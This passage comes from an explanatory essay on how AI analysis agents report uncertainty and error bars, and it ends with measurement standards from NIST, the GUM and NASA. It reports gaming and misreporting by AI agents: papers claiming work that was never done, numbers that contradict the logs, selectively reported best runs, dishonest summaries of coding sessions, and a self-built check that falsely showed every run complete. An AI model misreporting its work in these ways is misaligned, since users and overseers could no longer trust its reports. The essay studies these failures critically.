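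The table shows the median estimate and the interquartile range at three stages, all in percent a year. The last column gives the choice that explained most of the initial variance.

| Feature | Median | Spread at first | After reviews | After example reports | Most important choice (share of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.7 | Absolute or signed values (17%) |
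| Quoted spread | −6.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Logarithms or raw values (88%) |
| Realized spread | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 | How to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Logarithms or raw values (21%) |
| Price impact | −10.3 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 | Type of measure (62%) |

The agents disagreed most about trading volume. The 90 agents that added up the dollars traded found that volume grew about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because the fund's price rose so much that fewer shares were worth more dollars. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so someone reading a single report would have seen a convincing result and no sign that many other agents had found the opposite.

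"Trading volume" has two meanings, so a good report would give both answers instead of one answer with a wider error bar. The instructions did define the quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), and all 150 agents found that it had fallen.

Other disagreements are harder to classify. Among the agents that measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, the correlation between one price change and the next, the median estimate was +1.6% a year for those that used absolute values and −0.6% for those that used signed values. Efficient prices should have an autocorrelation near zero, so the absolute value arguably fits the question better. The spread between agents can therefore come from weak choices as well as from equally good ones.

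*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a later paper on the same experiment, compares the spread of the agents' estimates with the standard errors they reported. The interquartile range of the estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times the median standard error, and more than three times for four of the six features. If the estimates were normally distributed, a 95% interval would contain the true value about 88% of the time at a ratio of one, and about 58% of the time at a ratio of three.

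Each model also had its own stable habits, which Gao and Xiao call "empirical styles". To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio, which compares price changes over longer and shorter periods. Opus agents usually fitted trends to the logarithm of the quoted spread, while Sonnet agents usually used the raw value. The two models' estimates differed significantly for all six features.

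As a result, running the same model many times can make a question look more settled than it is. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents with older OpenAI models, 34 counted shares, and the spread for trading volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7. The interquartile range can also hide a minority. Ten of the 50 Opus agents counted shares, but they would barely change the interquartile range for Opus alone, because the middle half of the estimates would all come from agents that counted dollars.

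### Knowledge or imitation

After the first stage, two AI reviewers commented on each report, and the agents revised their work. In their revisions, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point. But as many moved away from the median as towards it, and the spread hardly changed.

Each agent then read the five reports that the AI reviewers rated highest and revised its work again. The spread fell by 80–99% within some groups of agents using the same measure, but the overall spread grew for market efficiency and volatility. Many agents switched to the variance ratio, and two of the five example reports used a signed version of it. Some of the agents that switched used the signed version and found a trend of about +5.5% a year, while others used the absolute version and found almost no trend.

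The agents switched measures of trading volume in opposite directions. If they had learned which measure was better, they should have moved in the same direction. Two of the example reports used shares, two used dollars and one used the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. Gao and Xiao call this "imitation without understanding", and the pattern is hard to explain in any other way.

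The evidence on price impact, which is how far trades move prices, is more ambiguous. Four of the five examples used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to that measure. They may have recognised a better method, or just followed the majority. The set-up also encouraged copying, because the agents were told that the examples were the best reports and then asked for a revision. A better test would put a known mistake in the examples and count how many agents copy it.

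Feedback narrowed the spread more among human teams than among agents, although the two groups tested mostly different hypotheses. The human teams' spread fell by 47% over four stages, partly because of peer review. It is safest to measure the agents' spread before they see each other's work, because close agreement after that may only show that they read the same examples.

### How agents compare with human analysts

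Human analysts disagree even about a well-known question. In a project published in 2018, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave agents this dataset and two others, and specified the exact quantity to estimate, which should have prevented disagreements like the one over trading volume. An AI auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still disagreed, and on a question about television news and political views, they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Some of this disagreement was deliberate, because some prompts told the agents to look for support for the hypothesis. But agents also differed in which variables they controlled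 for, how they pooled the survey years and how they calculated standard errors.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave AI agents the same data and hypotheses as the 164 human teams. With the top and bottom tenth of the estimates left out, the agents' range was narrower than the humans' for five of the six hypotheses. One reason is that no agent made the mistake of using relative changes to analyze market efficiency, as more than half of the human analyses did. Compounding the average daily relative change over a year makes the yearly figure too low. But the agents also never removed or capped extreme values, which about a third of the human analyses did. A narrow spread alone therefore doesn't show whether agents followed good practice or all left out the same step.

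*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* seems more reassuring. Claude Code and Codex each made 20 attempts at a question about immigration and social policy that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code tried an average of 53 models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' models matched a human one on all 174 recorded choices. But on the main outcomes, the agents' estimates were distributed much like the humans'.

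The estimates still varied. With Codex, about 23% were significantly negative and 16% significantly positive. The conclusions were more uniform, with only 5 of the 40 runs supporting the hypothesis under the ordinary prompt. These agents looked at many estimates, most of them close to zero, before reaching a conclusion. Gao and Xiao's agents each reported one estimate per feature, and several of the trends were large. This probably explains why the two studies leave such different impressions.

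On the same immigration question, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* measured how much the choice of analysis matters. It collected 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review, from agents with views for and against immigration and agents with no stated view. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040, while the average 95% confidence interval was 0.014 wide. Adding the two as variances gives an interval about 0.042 wide, so the ordinary standard error adds only about 0.002 to the width. The range depends on which analyses are included, and this one covers every model the agents tried, not just the ones they chose to report.

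The same study proposes reporting where a result falls within this range. Its m-value is the probability that a randomly chosen defensible analysis gives a result at least as extreme. One human analysis gave an estimate 12 standard errors below zero, which is strong evidence by its own error bar, but its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 3% of defensible analyses would give a result at least as extreme. An analyst with such an outlier should defend the choices behind it, though the analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

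### Two sanity checks

Researchers at Berkeley and Microsoft have developed a test of whether an agent's conclusion survives changes that shouldn't matter. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex, which answered yes-or-no questions on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The procedure for each dataset was:

1. Make five harmless changes, one at a time: add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with generic ones, swap the column names around, tell the agent that the answer is probably yes, or tell it that the answer is probably no.
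2. Run the agent 20 times with each change, which gives 100 answers.
3. Shuffle the values in every column separately. This destroys all the relationships in the data, so a "yes" can no longer be justified. Then collect another 100 answers with the same five changes.
4. Apply the Yes check, which tests whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50.
5. Apply the Overlap check, which draws a smooth curve through each set of answers and measures the area the two curves share. An overlap of 0 means that the agent's answers on real and shuffled data are completely different, and 1 means that they are identical. To pass, the overlap must be below 0.2.

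| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
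| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin monkeys win a contest? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |
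| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Do culture and age affect how far children follow a majority? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five conclusions passed both checks. But the agent answered "yes" to each of the eleven questions in at least one run on the real data, so a user who ran it only once could have got a "yes" to any of them. The agent sometimes gave a strong "yes" even on shuffled data, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

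Swapping the column names could lead even a careful analyst to the wrong column. But the type of change explained only about 2.5% of the variance in the answers, so most of the instability had other causes.

The schools and mortgage results were borderline. On the question about schools, the agent's average answer was 56 on real data and 17 on shuffled data, so it was clearly responding to something in the real data, but it failed the Overlap check because its answers varied so widely. The mortgage result passed with a lower average. Most of the other classifications settled within five to ten runs, but the mortgage result needed nearly 100, so the checks take many more runs where the answer is most in doubt.

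Passing both checks also doesn't show that a conclusion is true. Shuffling removes every relationship in the data, including misleading ones. If attractive instructors got better ratings only because they were younger, an agent that forgot to adjust for age would still say "yes" on the real data and "no" on the shuffled data. The checks detect conclusions that come from noise or unstable choices, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

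People were no more consistent than the agent on the red-card question. Three data scientists scored the 29 human teams' reports on the same scale, and 76% were above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were spread more evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40.

### Asking an agent how sure it is

Asking an agent how stable its conclusion is would take much less computation than running it 200 times. Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether an agent could judge this stability by giving a second agent the data, code and conclusion from each run. They asked it how many of 100 repeat analyses, with slightly different reasonable decisions, would give a more positive answer, then compared its estimate with the share of the other runs that did.

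The correlation between the estimates and actual rank was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, so the estimates accounted for only about 12% and 3% of the variation in rank. Most estimates were between 30 and 70. That range is sensible for an agent that can't tell whether a run is typical, but it gives the user almost no information. Self-assessment was least informative on the shuffled data, where a false "yes" would do the most harm. The experiment used one model that is now about a year old, and a newer one might do better.

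If an agent says it is "90% confident", the user shouldn't assume that nine out of ten repeat runs would agree. Repeating the analysis is a better way to find out, and it needn't cost much. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the median cost of a first analysis was $3.17, so ten would cost about $32.

Ten runs of one model can still miss an alternative. If an Opus agent has an 80% chance of measuring trading volume in dollars, ten independent runs will all use dollars about 11% of the time. On market efficiency, even 50 Opus runs never produced an autocorrelation measure. It is therefore better to split the runs between model families and keep the agents from seeing each other's work.

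Agents may be better at listing alternative analyses than at predicting their effects. After their experiment, Gao and Xiao developed a method in which one agent lists the choices an analyst could make, a second rules out invalid options before seeing any estimates, and a third runs many combinations of the rest. Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten published papers, for $28 to $96 each. The agents listed between 138 and 266 options per paper. The share of analyses that kept both the direction and the significance of a published main result ranged from 0% to 78%.

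These shares are not probabilities that the findings are true. A small study can lose significance under many reasonable analyses even if its conclusion is right, and the method counts near-duplicate analyses separately. The list also depends on the model that writes it. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with an OpenAI model, they reached the same overall conclusion for six of the ten papers, and most of the disagreements were about how to calculate the uncertainty.

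## What happens to uncertainty in the written report

In Schwartz's project, Claude removed part of the uncertainty before it drew the plot. An agent can also calculate an uncertainty correctly and then fail to convey it in the written report. Suppose the agent in the running example has saved a results file with the estimate of 10.0, the three components of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the combined standard uncertainty of 0.70. It has also recorded in its log that two of the five alternative models failed to run, so the 0.6 depends on the other three. The user reads only a short summary, which can misrepresent the uncertainty in at least four ways.

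| Failure | Sentence in the summary | What the reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Missing interval | "The estimate is 10.0." | The result is exact, or nearly so |
| Caveat left in the log | "The estimate is 10.0, with a standard uncertainty of 0.70." | The agent tested every alternative model |
| Number attached to the wrong quantity | "The estimate is 10.0, with a total uncertainty of 0.2." | The result is 4.5 standard deviations from the theoretical value of 9.1 |
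| Wording stronger than the result | "The estimate of 10.0 ± 0.70 confirms the theory." | The true value is close to 9.1, although values up to 11.4 also fit the data |

A reviewer who reruns the code will get the same 10.0 and 0.70 in every case, and won't find the mistake without comparing the summary with the files.

### Papers that don't match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out a research project and describe it accurately. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects with no time limit, and submitted a paper, code and logs for each project. GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers on three gates: integrity,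 completeness and the scientist's own standard for success.

Only 21 papers passed the integrity gate, and none passed all three gates. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. A paper fails the integrity gate if it breaks a single rule. If passing 90% of the rules were enough, 31 papers would have passed, all from the same three agents.

Among the 114 papers that failed, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. These categories aren't specific to error bars, but some of the failures affect them. One paper claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and error bars in machine learning are often based on the scatter between seeds. One missing seed changes a standard error by only about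 5%, but the discrepancy shows that the agent wasn't writing from its records.

Missing records are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check an error bar. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files were inadequate. The tasks required, for example, a plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed, and a record of everything the agent tried. A reader needs the plan to see whether the agent chose its analysis after seeing the results, the logs to recalculate the error bar, and the record of attempts to know how many results the agent could choose from.

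Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 projects. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one setting. It then built a completeness check from the script instead of the plan, and the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. Even a summary that copied this figure exactly would have wrongly implied that all the planned runs were complete.

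GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the best-scoring agent, which is a reason for caution. The scientists agreed with the grader on all 41 of their judgements about whether a paper had met its goal, but Lee and colleagues didn't ask them to check the integrity verdicts.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An unsupported number in an agent's paper is usually taken from the wrong place in the agent's files, not invented. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. Of the 211 that were results, 158 came from the right place in the agent's files. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Only six were missing from the files, and the agent may have calculated some of those without saving them.

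The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After adjusting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Their figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all results lacked proper support.

Some of the misattributed numbers were measures of uncertainty. One paper gave its proposed method's result as an error of 0.045, but that number was a standard deviation from a different run. Agents also reported the result from a single seed as an average over several. The standard error of a single run is √3 ≈ 1.7 times that of an average of three, so readers would trust such a number more than they should.

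The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In the running example, this check would accept "a total uncertainty of 0.2" because 0.2 is in the results file. The check accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers in the agents' papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

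They therefore built a checker that also looks at what each number describes:

1. Find every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. Score each entry by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell around the number.
3. Repeat this for up to ten decoys close to the reported number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. Certify the number only if its best score reaches a fixed threshold and beats every decoy.

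The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were correct. But it certified only about a third of the numbers that annotators could trace. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were also correct, so a lack of certification is a reason to check a number but not evidence that it is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

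Matching exact words is useful for error bars, because a file's labels for a mean and a standard deviation may differ by only a few letters. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the labels by general meaning instead, the checker did much worse. However, the checker ignores whole numbers and numbers with one significant digit, so it would skip sample sizes, numbers of seeds and many error bars, including all three components in the running example.

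Agents could avoid most of these mistakes by inserting numbers from their result files automatically instead of retyping them. They could also keep a provenance ledger, which records the source of every number. An agent could still select the wrong entry with either method, but the mistake would be easier to find.

On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. The benchmark's grader rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity highly, even though the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the grader looks at a few headline numbers per paper, which Opus 5.5 gets right. If so, the grader could easily miss an error bar deep in a results table.

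The pass rate also depends on the grader. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both graders ranked the OpenAI agents first, the Anthropic agents second and the open-weight agents last, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rate of 21 out of 135.

### Caveats that stay behind

The original grader found selective reporting in 5% of the cases where it checked for it. The true rate could be higher, because an analysis can look sound even when the agent chose it for its result, and the records that would reveal the choice were often missing.

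Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a clearer example from InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Epoch AI. Agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they were aware of it. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a reader who sees only the best run gets a biased estimate and can't tell how much the runs varied.

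The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested also tended to leave their corrected p-values out of the opening of the report. A fixed place for caveats in the summary might help with both problems.

### Handoffs between agents

A result may pass through several agents before it reaches a person, and each may leave something out. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an agent makes a shaky decision and passes on only the outcome, and the next agent treats the well-formed answer or command it receives as more reliable than it is.

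Suppose one agent gives its preferred search query a 95% probability of being the best, while another prefers the same query at only 36%, with two alternatives at 34% and 30%. Both pass on only the query, so the agent that receives it can't tell the two cases apart. It can re-examine the query and perhaps find a fault, but it can't recover how close the original decision was.

An agent that receives an estimate of "10.0" with no uncertainty attached can't know whether the standard uncertainty is 0.2 or 0.70. Passing on the total uncertainty is better but may not be enough. Suppose a second agent averages this result with another that has the same uncertainties and shares its calibration and model errors. If the agent knows only that each result has an uncertainty of 0.70, it may treat them as independent and get 0.70/√2 = 0.49. The correct figure is √(0.04/2 + 0.09 + 0.36) = 0.69, because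 averaging reduces only the statistical part. The second agent needs the full error budget and has to know which errors the two results share.

Shi and colleagues tested the general idea with Qwen-1.5B, a small language model that answered trivia questions using web search. They collected 20 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They labelled the model as uncertain about a question if its answers were spread over many groups. They trained a classifier to predict this label from different kinds of information. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one (0.5 is chance).

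| Information passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70% |
| Answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 77% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubts | 0.785 | 79% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. By the paper's stricter threshold, the model was uncertain about 79% of the questions, so if the classifier used that threshold, always predicting "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as using the written description. The AUROC figures don't have this problem, and they suggest that a written description preserves more than a single score.

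This is still weak evidence about how agents behave. The receiving component was a classifier, so no agent had to decide whether to trust an answer or check it. Shi and colleagues also report that passing on an uncertainty signal made every model they tested less overconfident, but they give no figures or method. The experiment also didn't involve analysing data or calculating error bars.

Shi and colleagues favour passing part of one model's internal state to another. This requires compatible models and access to their internals, and people can't read the internal state. For quantitative work, a written error budget looks more practical. It shows where the doubt comes from and how large it is, and both people and other models can use it.

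### How the request changes the conclusion

A report can include every number and still overstate or understate the results in its wording. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) isolated the wording step by giving a language model a finished summary of a study's results and asking what the study showed, so the model had no data to analyse and nothing to calculate.

They invented four summaries. One described a real effect, and another described an apparent effect that came from a confounder, the length of the responses in the study. The other two described null results (no significant effect), one from a study large enough to rule out all but tiny effects and one from a study too small to do so.

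They combined each summary with four prompts: a neutral request and requests for complete honesty, the strongest case that the findings mattered, and brutal criticism. Each combination produced 30 responses, 480 in total. A judge model was given the correct interpretation and decided whether each response had reached a wrong conclusion.

| Data | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Brutally critical |
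|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null, large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null, small study | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 97% and 100% cells account for 59 of the 88 wrong conclusions, or about two thirds, though Balani and Panda write that they account for nearly all of them. The brutally critical prompt with the small study accounts for another 21.

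In the 100% cell, the model called the small study's result a clean or credible null, which understates the uncertainty in that result. For one of the measures, the large study's 95% confidence interval ran from −0.006 to 0.004, so any effect must be tiny. The small study's interval ran from −0.171 to 0.024, which includes zero but also effects almost as large as the 0.192 in the "real effect" summary, though in the opposite direction. Neither study found a significant effect, but only the large one justifies concluding that there is no effect worth worrying about.

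Most of these responses mentioned the small sample, and most correctly declined to claim a positive effect, so a careful reader would be less misled than the 100% figure suggests. Oddly, a prompt asking for positive findings made the model more confident in a negative one.

The 97% cell has the opposite error. The confidence interval for the real effect ran from 0.171 to 0.213, and would have to be about nine times as wide to reach zero, but the model still treated the effect as suspect. One of its reasons was the sample size, which the interval already accounts for, so counting it again overstates the uncertainty. It also objected that the effects were too uniform across groups of tasks, and that the study had used the same model as its own judge. These could be real systematic errors, which a confidence interval doesn't cover, and a good report would mention them and estimate how much they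 matter. Suspecting the uniformity wasn't unreasonable, since the data were invented.

The prompt also included instructions to focus only on weaknesses and not to look for positive interpretations, so the 97% partly measures how well the model followed instructions. A user who wants criticism would do better to ask for the main conclusion first and the weaknesses separately.

There is no sign that asking for honesty helped. With the small study, the average number of hedging words fell from 6.8 with the neutral prompt to 1.6 with the honesty prompt. Wrong conclusions rose from one in 30 to four in 30, though that rise could easily be chance.

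The confounded effect was the only one that no prompt could distort. This may be because its summary explicitly listed a failed robustness check, while the small study's summary marked the outcome only as "unclear". If so, an agent's code could protect a conclusion from distortion by writing a plain verdict into the results file, such as "too few observations to rule out a large effect", and this would be easy to test.

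All of these percentages rely on the model judge. Balani and Panda don't name the judge or the model they tested, and they report no human check of the verdicts. The judge also seems to have been inconsistent. It had a separate label for responses that reached the right conclusion in a misleading tone, and it gave this label to all 30 responses in the 97% cell. It therefore marked at least 29 of them as both right and wrong in their main conclusion. The contrast between 0% and 97% is probably too large for such errors to explain, but they may explain the smaller differences.

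### What developers test

Developers have begun to measure whether models describe their own work honestly. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an evaluation in which a model must summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

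That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean these models' longer reports are reliable. In *Into the Unknown*, the grader found false claims of completed work in 9 of Fable 5's 15 papers and 9 of Opus 4.8's. The two results are compatible because a paper contains many statements about the work, and one false statement is enough for it to fail. If each statement had a 4.6% chance of being false, a paper with 20 independent statements would contain at least one false claim 61% of the time. An agent may also not notice that it never ran an experiment, whereas a failing test is hard to overlook. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

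Other measures cover honesty more broadly. *Section 4a*, from a set of third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 10 out of 10 for honesty in coding tasks when it had a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or user), but such a score is little evidence that a model reports intervals properly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same notes, lists the card's criteria for honesty, which include expressing appropriate uncertainty and not misleading people through framing. An agent that drops an error bar would violate the first, and one that presents a small study as clear evidence of no effect would arguably violate both.

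Anthropic has also examined real use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post, describes the June card's account of failures across 886 internal sessions. Mythos 5 presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Presenting a guess as a fact hides all of its uncertainty, so this failure is closer to the problem with error bars than a failing software test is.

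None of these measures specifically tests error bars, but the coding test would be easy to adapt. A developer could give the model a results file with a wide interval and a log that records a failed fit, then ask for a three-sentence summary. The score would be how often the summary includes both the correct interval and the failure. Repeating the test with prompts that make clear which result the user hopes for would show whether the model still reports the uncertainty when it is unwelcome.

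## What measurement standards would require of an agent

A calibration laboratory's customer receives a certificate with a number and an uncertainty but can't see the work behind them, so measurement standards specify what the laboratory has to report. An agent's user is in much the same position. Most of these rules also make sense for agents, because they concern what a report contains rather than who wrote it.

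### What a laboratory has to report

NIST, the US national measurement institute, sets out its policy in Technical Note 1297. A report must give either the combined standard uncertainty, or the expanded uncertainty and the coverage factor k. The report, or a published document it refers to, must also include:

- a list of all the uncertainty components, sorted into Type A (statistical) and Type B (everything else);
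- a detailed description of how the laboratory evaluated each one;
- an explanation of how it chose k, if k is not 2;
- the basis for any probability, such as 95%, that it attaches to the interval.

One of NIST's sample uncertainty budgets has nine entries for measuring an end gauge, a metal block of precisely known length. The largest is 25 nanometres, for the calibration of the reference gauge, followed by 16.6 for a possible temperature difference between the two gauges. The total is 34 nanometres. The three entries that come from repeated observations combine to 9 nanometres, so a laboratory that reported just the scatter in its data would understate the uncertainty by a factor of almost four.

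The GUM also asks for the value of every input, the correlations between inputs, and the formula that connects them to the result. If the formula exists only as a computer program, the report can cite the program, which suits an agent. By the GUM's test, a good report lets someone update the result later. Suppose the calibration laboratory in the running example announces that its certificate should have given 0.9 at two standard deviations, not 0.6. A reader can then replace the 0.3 with 0.45 and get a new total of 0.78, but only if the report gave the budget of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 as well as the total of 0.70.

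The GUM also discourages writing a standard uncertainty after a ± sign, because many readers will take "10.0 ± 0.70" for a 95% interval. Writing "10.0, with a standard uncertainty of 0.70" is safer. Expanded uncertainty is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a factor k. In a NIST example, a 100-gram weight has a standard uncertainty of 0.35 milligrams, so its expanded uncertainty is 0.70 milligrams with k = 2. If the 0.35 comes from about ten readings, the same level of confidence requires k = 2.26, and the expanded uncertainty is 0.79 milligrams. A reader who sees 0.79 without k and assumes k = 2 will calculate the wrong standard uncertainty.

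NIST normally leaves out uncertainty that depends on how the customer will use the result, such as possible damage to a calibrated weight on its way back. It may warn about such effects, and if it includes them in the total for the customer's convenience, it has to say so. An agent that estimates the effect of last year's price rise should likewise give the uncertainty for last year and warn separately that the effect may be different next year.

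Accreditation makes some of these rules compulsory. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to identify the contributions to uncertainty and account for all the significant ones, including those from sampling. If a test method rules out a rigorous evaluation, the laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience. UKAS, the British accreditation body, follows the GUM in its guidance on these requirements, *The Expression of Uncertainty and Confidence in Measurement* (2022).

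### When the uncertainty comes from a simulation of the errors

The usual combination formula can fail if the result is a strongly nonlinear function of its inputs, or if one component has an unusual distribution. JCGM (2008), a supplement to the GUM, covers these cases with a Monte Carlo method. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for each input, repeatedly draws a random value from each distribution, and calculates the result for each set of values. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty.

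An agent should report the estimate, its standard uncertainty, the coverage probability, and both ends of the interval. It should also state whether the interval leaves equal probability on each side or is the shortest possible one, because these can differ. In an example from JCGM, a voltage of 1.024 has a 95% interval from 0.983 to 1.088. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, which a single ± figure would not show.

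In the running example, the difference is small. If the statistical and calibration errors are normal and the model error is uniform, the 95% interval is ±1.29. The rule k = 2 gives ±1.4, which has a coverage of about 97%. An agent can do this calculation in seconds, so it has little excuse for relying on the approximation when the difference matters.

JCGM separates formulating the problem from calculating the result. Formulation means defining the quantity, listing the inputs, building the model and assigning the distributions, and it requires knowledge of the measurement. The calculation that follows needs no further expertise. The same division is useful for agents, because a million random draws will not fix an uncertainty budget that omits the largest term. A reviewer with limited time should therefore mostly check the formulation.

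### Comparing a simulation with an experiment

Engineers often judge a simulation by comparing it with an experiment. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, provides a method for this. It separates the error that comes from the model itself from three other sources of disagreement, which ASME (2026) also lists in a recent teaching module:

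- numerical error, for example from dividing the object into pieces that are too large, which engineers estimate by repeating the calculation with smaller pieces;
- input error, from imperfectly known quantities such as a material's conductivity;
- experimental error in the measurement used for the comparison.

Let S be the simulated value and D the measured one. The simulated value equals the true value plus the model, numerical and input errors, and the measured value equals the true value plus the experimental error. When you subtract one from the other, the true value cancels:

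E = S − D = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

The difference E is known, but the individual errors on the right are not. If the last three are independent, their combined standard uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and, if they are also roughly normal, the model error lies within E ± 2u_val with about 95% probability.

Suppose an agent simulates a heat exchanger and gets 105 watts, while an experiment gives 100. The standard uncertainties are 1 watt from the numerical solution, 2 from the inputs and 2 from the experiment, so u_val is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 watts. Doubling u_val to get an interval puts the model error at 5 ± 6 watts, or from −1 to 11. If the agent considered only the experimental uncertainty, it would get 5 ± 4, conclude that the model was wrong, and perhaps start changing a model that was fine.

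The full interval for the model error includes zero, so the agent could truthfully write that the simulation agrees with the experiment, even though the model might be 11 watts too high. A noisier experiment would make agreement easier, just as the agents' large uncertainties in the ALEPH analyses produced small pulls. The agent should therefore report the interval as well as the agreement.

If the same faulty thermometer affects several quantities in the comparison, their errors are correlated and the simple sum of squares no longer works. ASME has a separate procedure for measurements that share an error source.

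The agent also can't reuse u_val as the uncertainty of its next prediction. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, calls uncertainties "traveling" if they apply wherever the model is used, as errors in its form and parameters do. It calls the uncertainty of one experiment's measurements "non-traveling" because it doesn't carry over to other uses of the model.

### Warnings that have to reach the decision maker

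The standard NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024) has the most useful rules for an agent's summary. It covers models and simulations that support important decisions, from building the model to presenting the results.

Anyone who reports a result to a decision maker has to give a quantitative estimate of the uncertainty, a qualitative description of it, or a clear statement that neither is available. They also have to describe how they got the estimate. A qualitative description such as "small" needs justification too, for example from an expert or a similar problem that someone has already quantified.

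The report must include explicit warnings about problems such as violated assumptions, results that missed the acceptance criteria, known defects, and error messages from the run. It must also include at least a qualitative estimate of their effect. A warning is also needed if there is no evidence that a requirement was met.

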